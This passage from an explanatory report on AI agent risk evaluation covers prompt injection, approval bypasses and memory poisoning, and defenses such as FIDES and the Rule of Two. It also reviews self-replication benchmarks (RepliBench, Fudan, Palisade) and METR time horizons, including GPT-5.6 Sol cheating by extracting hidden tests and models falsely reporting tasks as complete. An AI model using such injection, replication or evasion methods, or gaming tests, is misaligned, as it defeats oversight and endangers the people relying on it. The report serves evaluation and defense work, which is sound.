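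| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan |

XPIA was the testers' most reliable way into a system. Many of the most damaging attacks also required details of how the agent was built, which the testers could often get by asking the agent.

The weakness testers exploited most consistently was in human approval. Many products have a person confirm risky actions, but testers bypassed this step in several ways. People who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. In some agents, the model's output determines whether approval is requested, so text that influences the model can prevent the request. Testers also reached harmful outcomes through a series of small steps, none of which clearly needed review. In several tests, an outside message led to stolen data or access to further systems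 with no human action except starting the agent.

Microsoft recommends that fixed rules, rather than the model, decide when to ask for approval. Each approval request should describe the actual tool calls, because an agent's own description can make a harmful action sound routine. Approval should be stricter for actions that are hard to reverse.

The update is good evidence that these failures occur in real products, but weak evidence of how often they occur. It describes frequencies only as "high" or "very high", and red-teamers look for weaknesses rather than sampling ordinary use. Microsoft adds that testers will find approval bypasses, escalation between agents and contaminated sessions only by running whole tasks on the whole system, not by testing the model alone.

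### Memory poisoning

Many assistants keep notes about a user between sessions, such as their preferences and regular contacts. In memory poisoning, an outsider inserts false facts or instructions into those notes, and the assistant later treats them as if they came from the user.

Microsoft security researchers found companies attempting memory poisoning for advertising. They examined links in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 legitimate companies. The prompts were behind buttons and links, typically labelled "Summarize with AI", that opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request. The request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted attempts, and how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time. These prompts needed a click, but instructions hidden in an email or document can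 also alter memory, so XPIA can lead to memory poisoning too.

The red team often combined the two, since one successful injection can affect every later session. Suppose a planted email leads the office assistant to note that a supplier's invoices are already approved. Nothing harmful happens until three weeks later, when the supplier sends a false invoice and the assistant enters it in the budget sheet as approved. Testers who checked only for a harmful action in the first session would have recorded the attack as a failure.

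### Rules for combining permissions

Since no one can yet guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, some design rules assume that it will sometimes obey. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against building agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. He observes that in most of the cases he collected, vendors fixed the problem by closing the route through which data left. He has little faith in filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

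Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a server or altering a record, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as human approval.

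The office assistant has all three. The company could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, but then it would miss invoices from new suppliers. Without access to private data, it could not update the budget. The most practical choice is probably to let it write only to approved recipients and require it to ask the employee before taking any other consequential action. But this relies on human approval, the safeguard that Microsoft's testers bypassed most consistently.

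Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its job requires, and says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. Memory creates another gap because the rule applies within a session, and a poisoned note can bring an outsider's text into a later session in which the agent reads no outside mail.

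### Separating trusted from untrusted data

A more precise approach is to check each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the harness attaches two labels to every piece of data. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the restrictions on each piece carry over to the result. Anything derived from an untrusted email is therefore untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read text that draws on both.

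Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. The policy can require that the decision to act came only from trusted data, that every recipient is allowed to read what the agent is sending, or both. The recipient check limits the damage even if an injection succeeds. If the model follows a planted instruction to send the budget sheet to a stranger, the harness blocks the message because the stranger is not on the sheet's list of readers.

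Labels alone would make the assistant nearly useless, since everything it did after reading the morning mail would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the emails' text in variables and shows the model that plans the work only the variables' names. For the summary, the planning model passes the variables to a second model that has no tools. The second model's answer goes into another variable, which the harness can deliver to the employee. A planted sentence could still spoil the summary, but the planning model, which chooses the tools, never receives that sentence. If the plan depends on something in the emails, such as whether one contains a meeting request, FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room for instructions.

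CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses a similar separation. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can open a variable, but doing so restricts which tools the model can use afterwards.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against a basic agent with no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded, not counting cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES without checks allowed 21, because the planning model could still open variables and act on what it read. With checks, neither agent allowed any. The researchers also measured how many ordinary tasks each agent finished when nobody was attacking:

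| AgentDojo tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Kolluri and colleagues report that designs like FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion across AgentDojo by up to 30%. The loss is larger for some groups of tasks, including banking, where completion fell by 46 percentage points. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A more capable model can reduce the loss. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at working with variables. Both models are now old, so the loss may be smaller today.

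Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because the unprotected agent in a benchmark acts without supervision, while real products such as GitHub Copilot Chat require a person's approval for most actions that change anything. They counted only tasks that an agent could finish without approval. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks, and FIDES finished 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES that gives the planning model the policies, finished 59.1%.

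PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If the email lists ten jobs, she answers one question instead of ten. However, vouching removes the protection against anything planted in the email, so she would have to notice if one of the jobs came from an attacker.

These guarantees depend on correct labels, suitable policies and trustworthy tools. They do not cover a misunderstood request or a poisoned tool description. Attackers have already targeted the tools that agents rely on, and Help Net Security reports two cases from OWASP's review. The MCP package postmark-mcp went through fifteen harmless versions before its publisher added a line that sent data out. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, which many agent frameworks use to reach their models, was online for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads.

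### Does a finding describe the model or its permissions?

In the FIDES experiment, policy checks stopped every injection against the basic agent without making GPT-4o any harder to fool, so the difference in completed misuse came from the system around the model.

Keeping the tools fixed and changing the model also makes a difference, though not a consistent one. Kolluri and colleagues ran a basic browsing agent on WASP, a set of injection tests on imitation websites. They counted any test case in which planted text diverted the agent, even if the attacker's goal was not achieved:

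| Model | Imitation Reddit (36 cases) | Imitation GitLab (48 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 36.1% | 29.2% |
| o3-mini | 61.1% | 14.6% |

o3-mini was easier to divert than o1 on Reddit but harder on GitLab. The samples are small, but a tester can't assume that either model's diversion rate on one product will hold on another.

A tester can separate the two influences by recording both the tool calls the model requested and those the system carried out. If the office assistant requests an administrator key and the cloud provider refuses, a report that lists only completed harm would not show the model's weak robustness, and the company might learn of it only after giving the assistant broader credentials.

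An agent's actual permissions may also differ from those the company thinks it has set. OWASP's review includes a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool with a list of commands that its agent may run without asking. An attacker could tamper with the agent's environment so that a command on the list did something harmful, and the agent would still run it without asking. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, another coding tool, the agent's output could change the limits of its sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain it. A test of either product could have found harmful actions that the company's settings appeared to rule out.

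According to Help Net Security, OWASP uses the Replit deletion to argue that safety and security teams should work together on agents that act on production data. The assistant deleted the database unprompted, and an attacker could have exploited the same permissions that let it do so. Tighter permissions would protect against both unprompted actions and attacks, though only the unprompted deletion is evidence of the assistant's propensity to cause such harm.

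Permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but how close it gets to that limit depends partly on its skill. Given the right credentials, almost any model that can call a tool could delete a server. Renting a new server, installing software on it and keeping it running takes many more steps, and a model may fail at any of them. A test in which the attacker only wants a file sent or a payment made does not show whether the model could complete a longer task like this.

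## Replication capability: whether a model could copy and sustain itself

Tests of this ability took their present form in 2023 at ARC Evals, the evaluations team of a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center. The team is now a separate organisation, METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named the ability autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

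- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy is failing and try another

Self-exfiltration is not on the list because the team wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if somebody else leaked or stole a model's weights. The model behind the office assistant could therefore meet the definition even if it could not get its weights out of the developer's data centre.

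The team built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave them twelve tasks. One of the easiest was to find a password in a set of files. Harder ones included installing a small language model on a rented server and tricking a real student into giving up a university password by email. The student had consented, and the team intercepted the emails. Because the team was measuring ability rather than willingness, when an agent refused, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan, then let the agent continue.

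The team chose tasks that were easier than real-world replication, so an agent able to replicate should have completed most or all of them. The four agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from autonomous replication. They also warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and that fine-tuning the existing models could produce much more competent agents.

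### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) covers more of the process. The institute, a government body known as AISI, adapted a method that engineers use to trace a breakdown back to its possible causes. It started from a model replicating across the internet, worked backwards to the abilities the model would need, and sorted them into four domains:

| Domain | What the model has to do | Example task |
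|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run new copies | Open a cloud account, passing simulated email and text-message checks |
| Obtaining weights | Extract its weights from a controlled environment | Move a set of weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
| Replicating onto compute | Install itself on new systems | Set up working copies across a network that can then do the same |
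| Persistence | Keep its access to the new machines and avoid coming back under human control | Build a system for directing a network of machines |

The four domains contain 20 families of tasks. AISI ran them in sealed environments and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where it could. The best of the seven models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 for the hardest versions of the tasks.

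Models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as choosing a server of the right size on a provider's website or sending cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, a simple version of the "know your customer" procedure that banks use. The agent had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card, and many of the cards were crude drawings. AISI inferred that a model without a human accomplice would struggle to use ordinary financial services. It expected this result to become outdated quickly, because better image generators appeared soon after the tests. The models also had trouble with realistic defences around weights and with setting up copies that would keep running.

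Some failures may not reflect a lack of skill. AISI saw models report a task as complete without having done anything, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skip steps that seemed unethical. The ARC team overrode such refusals by hand. If an evaluator counts refusals as failures, the score understates what the model could do once someone trained the refusals away.

### What pass@10 measures

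Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the formula is the same as for the hundred emails. When each attempt has a 7% chance of success, all ten fail with probability 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, so pass@10 is about 52%. A pass@10 score above 50% can therefore come from a model that fails the task 93% of the time or from any more reliable model.

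As with injection rates, an average can hide large differences between tasks. *PenForge* (2026), which describes a system for breaking into test websites, reports five attempts at each of 40 targets. The system succeeded in 20.5% of attempts and broke into 30% of the targets at least once. If every target had been equally difficult, it should have broken into 68% of them. All the successes came from 12 targets, which it broke into about 3.4 times out of five on average, and it never broke into the other 28. More attempts would probably have added few new targets. A RepliBench score above 50% could likewise come from a model that does some tasks reliably and others never.

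Pass@10 suits tasks in which failure has few consequences and the agent can tell when it has succeeded. For example, an agent that fails to open an account with one cloud provider can try another. The success rate of a single attempt is a better measure for tasks such as taking weights from a guarded server, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives single-attempt success rates, averaged over ten tries at each task. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench families, the best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models scored above 60%. This measure is stricter than pass@10 and the set of tasks is smaller, so the 60% can't be read as a fall from the earlier result of 15 families in 20.

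The pattern across domains had not changed much. The best models were good at simplified versions of getting money and servers, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI judged that models were still unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and it had seen no model try to do so spontaneously. It acknowledged that it might be underestimating the models, because it often could not fine-tune them and did not always build special harnesses. The figures stop in summer 2025, before any GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 model was released.

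### From separate stages to a whole chain

RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately. AISI argues that a model that cannot do one of the parts probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model that can do every part separately could replicate.

One reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model gets the money and servers it needs in 90% of attempts, obtains its weights in 80%, installs a working copy in 70% and keeps the copy running in 50%. The average score is about 73%. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all four in a row is:

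0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.252, or about 25%

Success at one stage may well be related to success at another. A model that is good with server software will tend to do well at both installing a copy and maintaining it, so the same runs will succeed at both. This raises the chain's success rate, though never above 50%, the rate for the weakest stage. If different runs fail at different stages, every run could fail somewhere, because the four failure rates add up to 110%. Based on the four component scores alone, the chain's success rate could therefore be anywhere between 0% and 50%.

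Testing each stage separately may also overstate how well an agent would do at stages in the middle of a chain. When the evaluator tests model installation separately, the agent gets a clean server, but in a chain it has to use the server it rented at an earlier stage, which may have too little disk space. Its instructions may also be far back in a long record of previous steps.

Retries raise the agent's chance of success. If it could make up to three independent attempts at each stage, the four rates would rise to 99.9%, 99.2%, 97.3% and 87.5%, and the chain would succeed about 84% of the time. If it had to restart from the beginning after every failure, three attempts at the whole chain would succeed about 58% of the time. These gains require an agent that notices its mistakes and an environment that allows another attempt. An agent that wrongly believes its copy is running will not try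 again, and a provider may close an account after one suspicious payment.

### The Fudan experiments

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested a longer sequence of replication steps in single runs. They put 32 models into the same harness and told each agent to replicate itself, without explaining how. The agent had to log in to a second, isolated environment on the same physical server, install the missing software, transfer its weights and harness, and start both. A trial succeeded if the copy ran independently and answered requests.

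Of the 32 agents, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The 10% rate is based on one success in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Some agents also succeeded when the target had missing tools, restricted network access or too little storage.

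OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported much weaker results for stronger models. Pan and colleagues suggest that harnesses could explain part of the difference, since the developers had not published enough detail about theirs for others to reproduce the tests. The Fudan harness made the model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead. The tasks also differed. Fudan University's project website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, notes that models in the developers' tests installed a different, small model, such as Mistral-7B, while the Fudan agents copied themselves. Nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the harness without running the same models on the same tasks in both harnesses.

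The Fudan agents faced fewer obstacles than a model would in the real world. They already had permission to use the target, so they did not need to earn money, rent a server or break in, and they did not have to get their weights past any serious security. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the Fudan result as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. It finds that neither demonstrates sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

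The two results conflict less than those ratings suggest. An agent may be able to copy itself to a machine it can already use but unable to pass an identity check or keep a network of copies running. The Fudan experiment gives good evidence of the first ability but almost none about the other two.

### The Palisade experiments

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research also required the agent to break into a second machine. They told it to take over the machine through a website running on it, find the login details, and install a complete copy of a model and its harness. A run succeeded when the new copy answered requests.

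The researchers made the break-in easy. They planted one simple flaw in each website, left out the defences a real company would have, and stored the login details where a successful intruder would find them. They told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that machine had the graphics processors (GPUs) and disk space to run the model.

The Qwen models in the experiment are open-weight (anyone can download their weights), and each copied itself. The weights of Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers, so those agents copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

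| Model controlling the agent | Weights it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
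| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

The headline figure of 81% measures how often Opus 4.6 installed a different company's model. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have had to take its own weights from Anthropic, which the experiment did not test. Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring capability, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and succeeded in only 15% of all runs.

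Between May 2025 and February 2026, Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81%. The improvement came in the steps after the break-in, since Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but usually failed while transferring the weights. Opus 4.5 usually managed the transfer but got a reply from the new copy in only 6 of the 26 runs in which it started the model, compared with 29 of 34 for Opus 4.6. The results are good evidence that models have become better at installing other models. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model could break into a well-defended server, because the break-in was too easy to reveal differences between the Claude models.

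The runs also show how quickly losses accumulate over a chain of steps. Air and colleagues recorded each step that Qwen3.5-122B completed. On average, 85% of the runs that reached a given step completed it, but only 19% of runs finished all nine. Each step's rate counts only the runs that reached it, so the nine rates multiply to 19%. The largest loss came at the step where the agent had to start a second agent to do the copying, which only half the runs that reached it completed. The researchers had split the work between two agents so that neither would fill its context window. This loss therefore depends partly on their harness, and a better one might raise the success rate without any change to the model.

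Palisade then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from saved versions of successful copies, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. Combined with its 19% success rate on the first target, this means it would complete the series about once in a thousand times if it had one attempt at each target (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. This shows that a complete series is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

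A population of copies can grow even if most attempts fail. It grows on average when each copy makes more than one new copy before someone shuts it down:

new copies per copy = attempts before shutdown × success rate per attempt

At a 6% success rate, a copy would need 17 attempts to pass that mark. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make 17 attempts in less than a day. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines, though they did not test this. Each machine has to be reachable and vulnerable, with GPUs powerful enough to run the model.

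### Weights, harness or prompt

News reports use "self-replicating AI" for several different things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication strictly, as an agent deploying its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. The Qwen agents in Palisade's experiment did this. Such a copy does not depend on the original or on any company's service, so stopping it requires finding the machine it runs on.

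An agent can also copy its harness without copying the model. Suppose the office assistant uses its cloud credential to rent a server, installs a copy of its harness there, and includes the key that lets it send text to the developer's model. If an employee closes the original assistant, the copy keeps running. But both need the same hosted model, so the developer can stop them by cancelling the key. Pan and colleagues chose mainly open-weight models because a copy that relies on OpenAI's server stops when OpenAI turns the server off. Copying a harness still takes some of the skills that full replication requires, such as renting a server, installing software and keeping it running.

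A prompt that copies itself is different from a model that copies itself. Suppose a planted email tells the office assistant to add a hidden paragraph to every document it edits, and the paragraph contains the same instruction. A colleague's assistant later reads one of the documents, follows the instruction and adds the paragraph to others. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Cohen and colleagues in which a prompt spread between AI applications in roughly this way, through material the applications looked up.

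In this case, the text spreads but the number of agents stays the same. Every assistant involved was already running, on servers someone else was paying for. None of them had to obtain weights, rent a machine or install anything, and a model too weak to do those things could still copy a paragraph. A self-copying prompt is therefore evidence of weak robustness, not of replication capability. The company can stop it by removing the text from its documents and blocking the instruction, without tracking down any copies of a model.

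### Model size and network traffic

Security specialists object that language models are too large to spread like ordinary malware. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence argues that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos currently needs too much computing power to replicate itself. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also probably attract attention, according to the article.

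The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes around 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. An ordinary office would have a good chance of noticing if it suddenly sent out this much data.

Air and colleagues reply that the traffic would be less conspicuous in the places where a copy could actually run, because companies with GPU servers routinely move large models around. In some runs, the agent worked out that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and had the target download them from there instead of sending them itself. Nobody had suggested this. Smaller models also reduce the problem. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre GPU, and the researchers consider it small enough for high-end consumer hardware.

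Not every infected machine needs its own copy of the model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that uses a language model to plan its attack on each new machine. According to CleverHans, the research group behind the work, every machine the worm takes over provides either computing power or reach for further attacks. A small device could then run only the worm's harness and send its model queries to a captured machine with a GPU. Live Science reports that the worm spread to about 62% of a simulated 33-machine company network in a week.

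These replies work for open-weight models of moderate size. They do much less to answer Watkins's point about the most powerful models, whose weights are not available for download and may need specialised hardware. A frontier model would have to steal or recreate its weights to leave its developer, and then find enough hardware to run on. Air and colleagues accept that these are additional barriers, but suggest that a capable system might get around them by training a smaller model to imitate itself or by using a different model. Their experiments tested neither approach.

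A copy that avoids stolen machines has to pay for computing power. Air and colleagues put the rent for one suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy of Qwen3.6-27B would need to earn roughly $700 to $1,500 a month to stay online, and more to expand. It would also have to deal with expired credentials, failed payments and closed accounts for as long as it ran. Palisade's chain of copies faced none of these problems because the researchers had already rented the machines and ended the experiment after less than three hours.

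## Long-horizon operation: how long a model can work without help

Palisade's chain of copies ran for less than three hours. A copy that had to last for months would face longer tasks, such as tracing a fault through several programs, with nobody to correct its mistakes. The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

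### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task.

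METR then runs the agent six times on each task, and software checks the results. Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. To summarise the pattern, METR fits a logistic curve, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

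The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that b is about 0.58. On a curve this shallow, the model would still finish about 22% of tasks that take a person 40 hours.

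A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks that vary in difficulty for the model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The 2026 readings

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including the first four below. It added the last two models later in the year.

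| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |

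METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so the January figures are approximate. The width of the later intervals is a bigger problem. METR can only locate the point where a model's success drops if the set contains enough tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and he quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally either, partly because METR often had to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks. In the January set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

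When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

METR published longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figures available from it are second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for this length at the end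 of 2026 was 24 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but progress has probably been faster than she expected.

Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

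### Scoring an agent that works around its task

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

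METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the horizon above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

How testers score cheating can strongly affect an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times, finishing honestly twice, cheating three times and failing once. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 67% if the tester discards those runs. The agent's 50% horizon appears to be below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two.

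A run in which Sol cheated does not show whether it could have finished the task honestly, so marking the run as a failure may understate Sol's skill. Marking it as a success assumes that a similar shortcut would exist outside the test and be good enough there. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research.

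The right score depends on what the agent's success is meant to predict. If the office assistant is asked to repair a billing program and instead alters the tests so that they pass, the program is still broken, and the employee should count that as a failure. But an evaluator studying whether a model could escape a sealed environment would want to know that it can find hidden files and exploit bugs. A report can serve both by giving the horizon under each scoring rule and the share of runs that involved cheating. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so that share depends partly on the test.

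### Task length and running time

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can keep running. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take three hours to finish a task that takes a person 12.

An agent can also run for a long time while doing only short tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An office assistant that summarises the mail every morning for a year never needs a long horizon. Much of the work of keeping a server online, such as paying the bill, renewing a certificate and installing updates, is similarly repetitive.

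Reliability matters more than length for this kind of work. Suppose a copy has one daily chore, and a single failure ends its operation. At 99% reliability, it has about a 3% chance of lasting a year (0.99³⁶⁵). At 99.9%, the chance is about 69%. Most real chores allow a second attempt, though. For example, a cloud provider will usually send a reminder before it closes an account. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but that estimate is too far from the data to mean much.

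An agent cannot avoid long tasks when something breaks in an unfamiliar way. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A copy of a model whose software stopped working after an update could face this kind of task, and it would probably not recover if it lost track of the work after an hour.

A short horizon is some evidence that a model could not last long without people. METR used it this way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR judged that there was little risk of "rogue replication", partly because the horizon was on trend and OpenAI had made no critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. A horizon of a working week is much less reassuring, but it does not establish that a model could survive without people, because METR's tasks leave out much of what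 survival would involve.

### What the tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified so that software can score them. It acknowledges that these tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that performance drops substantially when the work is scored as a whole.

A self-contained task also has nobody working against the model. An unauthorised copy of a model on a company's servers would have to avoid attention, which an ordinary coding test does not require. If the company found the copy, its engineers would revoke the copy's credentials, block its network addresses and look for other copies. The copy would have to keep working while they undid its progress.

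The evaluator pays for the model and the machines, up to a set limit, while an independent copy would have to cover its own costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, a separate METR measure that includes spending. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tested six models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. Somebody else still provides the money, so an agent could do well on this measure without being able to open a bank account or find a customer.

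Finally, a test run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches its limit, and nobody shuts down one of its machines or deletes its notes partway through to see whether it can recover. An agent operating alone would have to notice such a loss, work out what was left and restore the rest, perhaps as a copy with no record of the earlier work.

### Agents on real research work

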